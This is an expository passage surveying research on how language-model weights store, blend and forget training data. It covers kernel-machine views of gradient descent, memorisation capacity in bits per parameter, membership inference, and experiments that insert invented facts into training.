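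Language models have a component called attention that can single out one stored item, but it works on the context. Attention compares the current token with each earlier one and applies softmax, a function that exaggerates the differences between the match scores. Gershman and colleagues call softmax a separation operator, which a linear layer lacks. In the three-episode example, the match scores were 1, 0.8 and 0. Multiplying them by 20 and applying softmax would give the first episode 98% of the weight, and the answer would be 0.99, close to that episode's own value of 1. This helps explain why a model can quote an article that a user has pasted in. It works only because the context keeps every token separate. Irie and colleagues considered using softmax on the training history too, but training would then need the full history at every step, which they call prohibitive.

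### Working backwards from the weights

Haim and colleagues nevertheless recovered training examples from the weights of small two-class image classifiers in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). If trained for long enough, certain networks approach a state in which the weights are a weighted sum of gradients from the few training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The researchers searched for images whose gradients would produce the trained weights in this way, and some of the results closely resembled real training images. They noted that networks often have more weights than there are numbers in the training set, which might seem enough to determine the images.

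The weights alone are not enough to identify the training data, according to Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025). *No Prior, No Leakage* proves that replacing two training examples with one in between gives a set that accounts for the weights equally well, if both examples have the same label and activate the same units. Splitting one example into two can also produce such a set. If the training data leave some directions of the input space unused, which is common for images, these alternative sets can be arbitrarily far from the real one. In the paper's experiments, reconstructions got worse as the search started with less knowledge of the range in which real data lie. The proofs cover two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes, so they do not settle what is possible with language models, but they show that the ambiguity in the three-episode example persists in a nonlinear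 network.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried something less ambitious with language models. They subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward, then searched public text for documents whose gradients added up to roughly that difference. To imitate a model that sorted news articles into four topics, they selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages. A model trained on these reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. The weights therefore contained a good deal of information about what the model had learned but much less about which texts it had learned from, since passages that were never in the training data could largely take their place. In a second test, on general web text, the selected documents also produced a much better model than random ones,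 although they were hardly any closer to the real training data by a standard measure of similarity.

### From one layer to a whole network

The dual form describes each layer separately. Domingos (2020) proved a similar result for a whole network in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine is an older kind of program that keeps training examples and makes predictions by comparing each new input with them using a similarity measure called a kernel.

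Let f(x) be one output of the network, such as the score for one token, and let ∇f(x) be the list of rates at which that output would change with each weight. If the learning rate is extremely small, the weights move along a smooth path. At each moment, training example i pushes them in the direction −L′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with the network's output for that example. A push changes the output for another input x to the extent that the two outputs depend on the same weights, which the dot product ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) measures. Adding up these effects over the whole of training gives:

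final f(x) = initial f(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ (∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)) dt

Domingos uses the name "path kernel" for the integral of the dot product alone. Two inputs are similar by this measure if training on one would have kept changing the output for the other. For a linear layer with a single output, ∇f(x) is x, so the dot product becomes the one in the dual form. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are in effect "a superposition of the training examples", and that the network compares a new input with all of them at once.

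The theorem requires the model's output to change smoothly with its weights, and it is exact only in the limit of an infinitely small learning rate. The strength that the formula assigns to each training example varies with the input x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed strength per example. Calculating the path kernel requires the training examples and the weights at every point along the path, but a finished model has only the final weights. "Stored" therefore means the same here as in the dual form, that each example influenced the result and someone with the full history could calculate by how much. Influence functions are an attempt to approximate this for real models by estimating how an answer would change if one document had counted for more or less.

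*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extended the theorem to the methods developers use in practice, including random batches, momentum and Adam, with small but finite learning rates. The formula holds up to an error that shrinks with the learning rate, more slowly for Adam than for the others. The proofs require smooth networks, so they cover networks that use ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero, only in regions where no unit switches on or off.

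Guo and colleagues describe the result as a form of memory, in which training stores information that later inputs retrieve by similarity. But their formula gives the expected output, averaged over all the random ways the software might have drawn its batches. Two runs that use the same documents in different orders therefore have the same expected output. The formula helps explain how a body of examples shapes a model's answers, but by design it omits the particular sequence of events in any one run.

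### Can a blended trace be a memory of one event?

Philosophers debated a similar problem in human memory long before language models existed. Someone who was unconscious during an operation may picture it accurately from the surgeon's description, but she doesn't remember it. In 1966 C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed that remembering requires the right kind of causal link. As Michaelian and Robins summarise the theory, a person remembers an event only if they experienced it and now represent it. The theory also requires a memory trace connecting the experience to the representation. Martin and Deutscher held that this trace must be a structural analogue of the event, meaning that its features correspond, perhaps imperfectly, to features of the event. *Memory* (Deutscher, 2017) presents the view that we remember only to the extent that we retain an analogue of some aspect of the event,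 and otherwise imagine or infer it.

Later defenders of the causal theory, including Sven Bernecker and Kourken Michaelian, dropped the structural analogue and adopted distributed traces, in which many memories share the same connections. Sarah Robins objects in *Representing the past* that distributed traces are incompatible with the causal theory. The theory requires that each memory can be followed back to its own event, she says, but traces in a distributed network cannot be told apart by when the person acquired them. Sutton and O'Brien argue in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory* that a distributed trace can still have the kind of content the theory requires.

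The arithmetic of a linear layer partly supports both sides. The second episode caused 0.4 of the answer, so there is a causal link. But Robins's objection describes the weights (1.4, −0.2) very well, because neither number corresponds to that episode or separates it from the first.

But sharing weights does not always cause such blending. Suppose a layer trains on (0.6, 0.8) with an error signal of 1 and on (0.8, −0.6) with an error signal of −0.5. Both episodes change both weights, which end at (0.2, 1.1). Because the inputs are orthogonal, the first input still produces exactly 1 and the second exactly −0.5. Real layers have thousands of inputs, so they have room for many nearly orthogonal patterns. A distinctive document could therefore leave a trace that the right cue recovers almost intact, which supports Sutton and O'Brien's view that distributed traces can have content.

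Yet the same layer also returns 0.2 for the input (1, 0), which did not appear in training. Its outputs have the same form whether or not the input appeared in training. Identifying the 1 as a memory and the 0.2 as a by-product would require further information about which inputs appeared in training, and the sum does not contain it.

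## How much a model's weights can store

A distinctive document can leave an almost intact trace in a layer with enough capacity, but in a large model billions of documents share limited capacity. To measure how much a model can store, researchers have to separate what it retains about particular texts from what it could predict without having seen them.

### Memorisation as compression

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make the separation by treating a language model as a tool for compressing text. They measure text in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a model gives a text the probability p, a standard method called arithmetic coding can shrink the text to about −log₂ p bits, and anyone with the same model can restore it exactly. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text needs. The researchers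 then add a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language, and count only what the trained model saves beyond it:

memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

When both models are available, the method uses whichever predicts the text better, so the result can't fall below zero. If the blog post about the melons and the five-dollar bag takes 90 bits with the reference model and 50 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of the post. A training text that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰ counts as almost no memorisation if the reference model can also calculate that value, even if the trained model recites all 31 digits.

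A weaker reference makes the trained model appear to have memorised more. The definition also covers only the content of a training episode, so a model could store all 40 bits about the melons without storing which blog they came from.

### Filling a model with random strings

Random strings avoid the problem of choosing a reference, because they contain no pattern to learn. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704 bits. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of these strings.

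Models with enough capacity memorised the small sets completely. On larger sets, the total amount memorised stopped growing at a level roughly proportional to the number of weights. One model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. The estimated capacity across all the models is about 3.6 bits per weight, with individual models between 2.9 and 3.9. Doubling the memory for each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored no training data.

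These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings. Filling the weights also took a lot of repetition. One model trained on 8 million strings about 256 times each, and still stored only about 55% as much as it did with smaller sets.

### Why other estimates are lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had earlier found, in *Physics of Language Models*, that models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained models on short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and other attributes. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits, which is the capacity of 8 weights at this rate. Models reached the rate when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only half of it when each fact appeared 100 times. The main experiments varied the wording and order of the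 sentences. A model could therefore be trained on a thousand versions of one person's biography and store the birth date as a single fact, so the rate measures semantic memory.

Three studies used other material. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used random labels to measure the capacity of their models for a study of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random 100-digit sequences of ones and zeros.

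| Study | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every bit saved in compressing random strings | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Bits needed to specify the facts at the model's level of accuracy | 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Sets of facts that the model got entirely right | 2.0–2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Bits saved on one random label per example | 0.8 |
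| Nguyen and colleagues | Sequences with at least 90% of the bits right | 0.5–1 |

Much of the spread comes from the scoring. Song and Ye's examples had four random input tokens and a label, and only the label counted toward the bits stored, although a model must also tell the inputs apart to attach the right label to each. Their setup also made storage harder. Their networks had only about 5,600 to 21,000 weights, and training used both dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, and very strong weight decay. By the formula for how old updates fade, τ was only 1,000 steps, so the networks had to keep relearning whatever they stored.

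Which weights are counted matters even more. Basareh and colleagues gave every subject, relation and object its own token, and each token needs its own row of weights in the model's input table. Their largest set held 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each. That comes to 2.2 bits per parameter across all the weights, but about 150 across the 4,617 weights outside the table. They argue that with longer training and better-tuned settings, the part of the network outside the table needs to grow far more slowly than the number of facts. But with their largest set, the table held 99% of the weights, and it grew in step with the facts.

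A model stores facts at a lower rate when much of its training text is not worth learning. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When they put a special marker in front of every useful text, the model stored half as much as it did without the junk. A model's capacity is therefore an upper limit, and how much of it goes to any one document depends strongly on the rest of the training data.

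### What happens when text exceeds capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with passages of web text, after carefully removing duplicates. As the dataset grew towards a model's capacity, the model's predictions on new text got worse. Once the dataset exceeded the capacity, the predictions improved sharply, a pattern called double descent. One explanation is that a model with no room left to store passages individually has to share information between them, and this sharing produces general knowledge. The amount of information a model held about a typical passage fell as the dataset grew.

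Models memorise some passages much more than the average. The researchers trained a model with 20 million weights on more English text than it could hold and looked at which passages it had memorised most. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in other languages, chiefly Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. A Japanese sentence overlaps little with the English passages, so they interfere less with the model's memory of it.

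Morris and colleagues also used capacity to predict how well membership inference would work. Membership inference tests from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Their test labels a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. They measure the test's accuracy with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing in this set-up. The score depends on the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of the dataset. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, their formula predicted scores of 0.95 with 19 million training passages and 0.55 with 171 million, and the measured scores were 0.96 and 0.55. The formula was less accurate for intermediate scores. When it predicted 0.75, this model scored 0.71 and a smaller one scored 0.66.

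The 171 million passages come to about seven tokens per weight. Current models train on a hundred or more, and at that ratio the formula predicts a score of 0.5. If that is right, this test can't show whether an average passage was in a current model's training data. The prediction doesn't cover unusual passages like the Japanese one, or more elaborate tests, so those cases require experiments on released models.

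### From bits per parameter to bits per token

The same researchers mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, a size that Meta used for Llama 3. At 3.6 bits per parameter:

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 GB

They put the training text at around 7 TB, about 2,000 times as much. Even that is probably too low, since 15 trillion tokens at roughly four characters each would fill about 60 TB as plain text. Spread evenly over the training tokens, the capacity is:

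2.9 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 0.002 bits per token

Comparing file sizes slightly overstates the storage needed, because a model that has learned English can predict part of a text and only has to store the remaining information. If general knowledge gave each token a probability of 0.20, as in the Canberra example, each token would still need 2.3 bits. A complete archive would then take about 1,200 times the model's capacity, and the model also needs room for grammar, facts and algebra. The ratio would be even larger if the capacity were 2 or 0.8 bits per parameter.

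*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the counts for a more recent family of open-source models. The smallest has 1.078 billion total parameters and was pretrained on 5.03 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be about 485 MB, or 0.0008 bits per training token. The model is dense, so it uses all 881 million of its core weights for every token, and counting only those gives 0.0006 bits.

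The choice of which parameters to count matters much more for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The model in *EMO* (2026) has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 1.05 trillion tokens. That gives 0.048 bits per token with total parameters but 0.003 with active ones. Total parameters are the better guide to storage. When Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used 8.8% of their weights at a time, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared open models on obscure factual questions. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%.

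This makes the shortage of space much less severe for the biggest models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, of which 49 billion are active. If 3.6 bits per parameter still holds at that scale, which nobody has tested directly, the total capacity is 720 GB. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, a number used only to match the Llama example, that would be about 0.4 bits per token. A complete archive at 2.3 bits per token would still be about six times too big, compared with 1,200 times in the Llama example.

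### Why a good learner keeps some details

With so little room, it might seem best for a model to discard everything peculiar to a single document. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that for some kinds of data this would make it less accurate. His argument concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "bird" to an input such as a photograph. By his definition, a classifier has memorised the label of a training example to the extent that its success depends on having seen that example:

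memorisation = P(correct when trained with the example) − P(correct when trained without it)

If the first probability is 0.95 and the second 0.10, the score is 0.85, and the classifier has largely memorised the label.

Photographs of birds come in many subtypes, such as a particular species seen from below against the sky. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. In a training set of n photographs, some subtypes will appear exactly once. Some of these make up about 1 in n of all bird photographs, so they are likely to turn up again, and remembering the one example helps. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever recur. A learner can't tell the two kinds apart from one example, and if it ignores both, it loses accuracy on the subtypes that return. It therefore does best by memorising both.

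Feldman calculates how much error results from not fitting rare examples, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subtypes. The subtypes' frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. A learner that ignored them all would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes. As supporting evidence, he cites training methods that protect privacy by limiting memorisation. On photographs of house numbers, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained normally. These methods also add noise to the training, so the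 limit on memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

Language has a long tail of rarely mentioned facts. The founding year of a small sports club, for example, may appear on only a handful of pages, and a model can't work it out by reasoning. Li estimates that storing such a year takes about 9 bits, even if the model can narrow it down to the last 500 years. Better training methods can fit the same skill into fewer weights. But Li found no detectable trend of this kind for obscure facts across 100 open models released over time, which suggests that these facts take up about as much room as they used to.

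Feldman's theorem requires that the rest of the data doesn't reveal the label, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, finds it unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. The theorem also concerns memorizing labels, not whole examples. For a language model, the equivalent is remembering the club's founding year, which doesn't require remembering the page that gave it. A model that has learned algebra has even less need to remember the melons in a problem it trained on.

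### A selective archive or a sparse index

On these estimates, a model can't store a full record of its training, but it could still keep a small selection of documents. The Japanese passage shows that models do retain some unusual text in detail, and Nguyen and colleagues found that even a single presentation can be enough. After training on one set of random sequences, their network of 57 million weights learned some sequences from a second set after seeing them once. But by the end of training on the second set, such networks had lost the first.

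An index could be smaller still, since it would store only a pointer to each document instead of the text. Suppose the 15 trillion tokens make up 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. A 34-bit number could identify each document. Another 20 bits could identify one of a million websites, and 7 more could give the document's position in the training run to within about 1%. At 61 bits per entry, 1% of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity would cover about 4.7 million documents. An index of all 15 billion would need 32 times that model's whole capacity, but only about 16% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. These estimates assume that a network could store such entries as efficiently as random strings, and they leave out the capacity needed to find the right entry from a question.

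Lack of space alone therefore can't explain why models don't normally keep even a partial record of their training episodes. The training objective is a more likely reason, since it rewards storing a document's source or date only when that helps predict the text.

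## Training experiments that follow facts and rules into the weights

Even if training does little to make a model retain a document's source, a single exposure to the document must change the model somehow. The effect is hard to measure with ordinary training data because nobody knows how many other pages stated the same fact. Researchers therefore invent facts, insert them at chosen points in training, and measure how the model's predictions change.

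### Invented passages in a real training run

For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used OLMo, a language model whose developers published its training data and its weights from intermediate stages of training. They resumed pretraining from these weights and added made-up passages, such as one about the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. A passage took up at most one of the 2,048 sequences in its batch.

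The researchers tested the model with probes, sentences whose final words it had to predict. Some probes copied a sentence from the passage, some paraphrased one, and the hardest required combining facts from several sentences. After each update, the researchers recorded the log-probability the model assigned to the final words.

This log-probability rose after every exposure, then fell while the model trained on other text. Because of momentum, the rise took several updates to peak. It was largest for copied sentences and smallest for probes that combined facts. The first exposure to a passage had more effect than later ones, as the algebra of error signals would suggest. A fact builds up in the weights through small gains, each of which partly fades before the next.

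To measure the fading, Chang and colleagues calculated what fraction of the total gain remained some time after the last exposure. If the log-probability rose from −12 to −8 and then slipped to −10, half the gain would remain. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates since the peak, this fraction fell in roughly a straight line:

drop in fraction retained = a × log(t₂ / t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two times after the peak, counted in updates, and the constant a measures how fast the model forgets. The model therefore loses as much between the 10th and 100th updates as between the 100th and 1,000th.

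The fitted line is straight and crosses zero at a definite point, although Chang and colleagues call it a power law, which would approach zero without reaching it. From that point, they propose a "learnability threshold". If a fact comes up less often than the threshold, the model loses each gain before the next one arrives and never learns the fact, however long it trains. This could explain why models know little about obscure subjects. The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on extending the fitted line to zero.

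Repeating a passage word for word produced larger jumps than paraphrasing it, but usually faster forgetting. In the model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate a for copied sentences was 0.25 after verbatim repetition and 0.21 after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing slowed forgetting less consistently at the latest training stage tested. When the experiment ended, about 1,100 updates after the last exposure, the overall gains from both kinds of repetition were similar. After paraphrasing, the model also did almost as well on reworded sentences as on copied ones. It had learned what the passages had in common and kept little of the wording specific to any one of them.

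Large batches also help a model accumulate facts that come up rarely. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, since the passage made up more of the batch. But the model also went through 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text, and the estimated threshold, measured in tokens, became dozens of times shorter.

### From biographies to facts

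Chang and colleagues started with models that could already handle language well. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from scratch to see how the ability to store facts develops. They used biographies of invented people, adapted from Allen-Zhu and Li's. They tested what the models knew about each person with sentences they had not used for that person in training, so reciting a memorised sentence would not help.

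The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each answer was, for example which universities had the most graduates. They then stopped improving for a long time, performing like an ideal model that had these frequencies but no information about any individual. Finally, they began to link people to their own attributes. The plateau took more training to get past when there were more people, growing almost in proportion to their number.

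During the plateau, the models were learning to use a person's name when predicting an attribute. This ability depends on attention, and the plateau disappeared when Zucchet and colleagues gave untrained models the attention patterns of a model that had passed it. The biographies used before the plateau ended helped the model learn how to look up facts about people, but Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the finished model does not retain the facts in those biographies.

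Varying the wording of the biographies also helps a model recall the facts when the prompt uses new wording. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained two versions of a model with 160 million weights, one on a single biography per person and the other on five with different wording. Given the wording from training, both versions predicted the first token of an answer correctly about 95% of the time. With new wording, the version trained on five biographies got the whole answer right 81.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the version trained on one. A larger model showed nearly the same gap.

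Wang and colleagues explain this with a mathematical analysis of a simplified network. When each person has only one biography, the surrounding words can serve as clues to the answer. When the same phrases appear with many more people and answers, they become poor clues, and the name is a better one. Measurements in the larger networks fit this explanation, because models trained on varied biographies attend more to names. In McClelland and colleagues' theory, Neil Armstrong's words are remembered longer than the family reunion for a similar reason.

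### What happens when training moves on

Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people after the models had learned one population. Performance on the original population collapsed within the first few hundred updates, before the models had learned much about the new one. Fine-tuning was difficult partly because the models already made confident, wrong predictions about people they had never trained on, and training had to undo these before it could teach the right answers. Like the linear layer that returned 0.2 for an unfamiliar input, the models gave the same form of answer whether or not they had any information about the person, although they were less confident on average about unfamiliar people.

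Zucchet and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to changes in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold many of the associations between names and attributes. Attention patterns barely changed, which suggests that the models could still look up facts in the usual way, and a small network with no attention showed the same collapse. The probability of the correct attributes also fell, so the models had lost more than the ability to put an answer into words.

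Mixing some of the old biographies into fine-tuning reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Wang and colleagues compared this method, replay, with regularisation, which penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier learning. In their analysis, regularisation changes how quickly the model reaches its new state but hardly changes that state, while replay does change it. In their experiments, a widely used regularisation method slowed forgetting early on, but the model eventually forgot about as many old facts as it did without the method.

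Developers who no longer have the old data can have the model generate a substitute. Wang and colleagues took informative snippets from the new training text and had the original model continue them, which brought out some of its existing knowledge. When these continuations made up a fifth of the training data, the model later predicted the first token of old answers 50% of the time, compared with 17% when the snippets were chosen at random. This loosely resembles hippocampal replay, but the model replays text generated from its general knowledge rather than a record of past training.

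### Copies, dilution and timing

In pretraining, a text competes with far more text, though it does not face one abrupt change of subject. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this competition by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear in the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment matters because a model might predict a widely copied sentence well simply because the sentence is ordinary.

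More copies led to stronger memorisation, but the same number of copies had less effect in the larger body of text. The 8-billion-weight model memorised less after 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion on nearly every task. How well a model knows a text therefore depends on both the number of copies and the amount of other training between and after them.

Timing had an even clearer effect. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter of training, intermediate versions of one of the smaller models had memorised the texts, but the finished model had not. When the copies appeared only in the last quarter, the finished model remembered more than when they were spread throughout. These models trained on 100 tokens per weight. At that ratio, settings chosen by Bergsma and colleagues' rule would make an update's influence fade over roughly 10% of the run. If the training settings were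 close to those, the contributions from the first quarter would have almost vanished by the end unless later text renewed them.

Wei and colleagues also found that a model can store a fact but recall it only when given certain cues. Their biographies listed details such as nationality, university, email address and occupation. When a prompt supplied all the preceding details, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens filled in the next one with nearly 100% accuracy after just 16 copies. It did much worse when given only the name. A model of the same size trained on paraphrased biographies did better with the name alone, at least when there were many copies. Wei and colleagues call this stronger semantic memory, as opposed to the verbatim memory that comes from exact copies.

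Some details from the same biography were also easier to extract than others. The model may correctly state where someone studied but fail to produce their email address. This is evidence that models don't memorise a document by storing one complete record of it.

### Does sharing weights cause the forgetting?

The timing results show that texts fade as training continues, but not that other texts cause the fading, since weight decay alone would weaken old updates. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, separated these influences in Pythia, a family of open models with published training data and intermediate weights. They studied passages for which the finished models, given the first 32 tokens, could reproduce the next 32 exactly.

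For each passage, they found the direction of weight change that would lower its loss fastest. They then used cosine similarity to compare this direction with the updates produced by other text. A positive value means that an update helps the model predict the passage, a negative value means that it hurts, and zero means that the directions are orthogonal, so the update has no immediate effect on the prediction.

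Memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the data had negative values through most of training. Weight decay and updates from other text kept weakening what the model had learned about these passages, but further copies repeatedly restored it. Memorised passages that appeared five times or fewer had values near zero on average, so other updates had little effect on them. This matches the arithmetic of the linear layer for orthogonal inputs, and it may explain how a model retains an unusual passage without many copies.

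Lack of interference is not enough for memorisation, though, because passages that the models failed to memorise also had values near zero. For memorised passages, an update from the passage itself lined up better with the direction that improved its own prediction. In the 1-billion-weight model, this similarity was about 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, 0.25 for rare memorised ones and 0.18 for those it failed to memorise. So a rare passage seems to need both a strong initial effect on its own prediction and protection from later updates.

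Eichin and colleagues call the memorisation of rare passages "recollection", but they tested only whether the models could continue the text, not whether they retained anything about the occasion of learning it. They also simulated updates only at the available checkpoints, left out momentum and used only 32 passages of each type. Their method shows which updates conflicted with a passage, but separating the weights would test more directly whether sharing them causes forgetting.

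Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) came close to running that test in *Memorization Sinks*. They made 70% of the units in a network's feed-forward layers available to every story in the training data and reserved the rest. Each story had an identifying number that determined which reserved units switched on whenever the story came up. There were many more stories than units, so stories could share reserved units. But each reserved unit was active for only some stories, which shielded it from most of the updates produced by other stories.

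The researchers then showed one story to the network every 40 updates. In an ordinary network, the loss on the story fell at each exposure and rose sharply in between. With reserved units, the swings became smaller later in training and the loss stayed lower. The network forgot less when the story shared less with others, which is good evidence that sharing causes a substantial part of forgetting.

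When Ghosal and colleagues separated the units completely, so that repeated stories changed only one group and all other stories changed only the rest, the network became worse at predicting new stories. Researchers had found the same trade-off between forgetting and generalisation in much smaller networks in the 1990s.

Reserved units also made memorised stories easier to remove. A network trained normally on 100 stories, repeated 128 times each, predicted them almost perfectly. In a network with reserved units, switching those units off raised the loss on these stories to about two-thirds of the level in a network that had not memorised them, with little effect on how well it predicted new stories. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the same method closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories.

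These reserved units are similar to the separate slots that ordinary weights lack, but the training software has to supply the number that selects the units for each story. When half the repetitions of a story came with the wrong number, the method separated memorised stories much less effectively. Ghosal and colleagues designed the method to remove memorised text. To use such units to remember its training, a model would have to find the right ones from an ordinary question, which would not normally include the story's number.

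### Facts that a model can no longer answer

A model may fail to answer a question even when its weights still hold the information. To examine this, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model with 4 billion weights 20 invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small set of additional weights and merged it into the model before moving on to the next.

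They compared two ways of teaching the facts. One repeated a single statement in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 different examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers and descriptions of the fact's consequences. The tests required models to apply the facts as well as recite them. For instance, one question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Immediately after learning a fact from repeated statements, models often stated it correctly but failed to apply it. Varied examples nearly eliminated this problem.

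After training on all 20 facts, the model taught with repeated statements answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly, compared with 46% for the model taught with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%. The drop with repeated statements is as severe as the one McCloskey and Cohen saw in 1989, even though this model began with extensive knowledge of language.

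O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples help a model retain a fact as it learns others. They taught the model one fact by either method, then ten more facts by either method, and measured how many questions about the original fact it still answered correctly. They repeated this with 24 different original facts.

| How the original fact was taught | Ten later facts taught with repeated statements | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
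|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts through repeated statements damaged what was already in the model, whereas varied examples did much less harm. The method used for the original fact made no clear difference. Training on one repeated sentence also moved the weights further, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of the updates, so smaller changes to the weights, rather than variety itself, might explain part of the benefit.

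They also tried to reduce interference with a penalty that pushed successive updates to use different directions in the weights. This lowered a measure of overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical, but accuracy on earlier facts hardly changed, at 46.7% compared with 44.4% without the penalty. Sharing could still cause forgetting, because there was very little overlap of this kind to remove and updates can interfere in ways the measure leaves out.

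The researchers tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact to find out what remained of the forgotten facts. Suppose the log-probability was −40 in the original model and −10 just after the fact was taught, a gain of 30. If later training lowered it to −19.3, it would still be 20.7 above its original value, and the model would have kept 69% of the gain.

That was the median across 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but could no longer answer any question about it. The original fact still affected the model's predictions, but about 69% of the wrong answers in these cases included content from a fact taught later.

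If later training has erased a fact, the weights contain no information that would help recover it, and the model has to learn it again from outside. If the model has only lost access to the fact, the information is still there but the usual questions do not bring it out, though a different cue or a small change to the weights might. Irie and colleagues' image classifier showed a simple case of lost access when its examples of clothing outweighed those of the digit 1. O'Neill and colleagues also cite work by Holmov and colleagues in which masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits made to models' facts.

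Lost access could plausibly explain the 54 cases, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers did not recover the missing answers, and they tracked only one statement per fact. Learning many similar invented statements might also have made the model more likely to predict any statement of that type, even if it had not retained the tracked one.

Another possibility is that the repeated training damaged the model's general ability to answer questions. Even training on varied examples lowered the model's average score on unrelated tasks from 81% to 62%. When the researchers put a taught fact back into the context, that model answered 77% of questions that required the fact, so it could still use information it was given. But they reported this check for the model trained on varied examples, while the 54 forgotten facts came from models trained on repeated statements.

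Whichever explanation is right, the remaining likelihood would not give the model a usable memory of its training. The model would have to be able to reach the memory from a cue and use it in an answer, but someone can detect this trace only by supplying the correct statement and inspecting the probabilities.

### Rules from records of particular actions

Experiments that train models on records of actions and test them on new cases show that practice leaves skills in the weights in a similar way. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 500 million weights on artificial worlds, planning puzzles and computer programs. In one puzzle, a robot gripper moves blocks. The same rules determine which moves are possible and how each move changes the arrangement, regardless of which blocks appeared in training.

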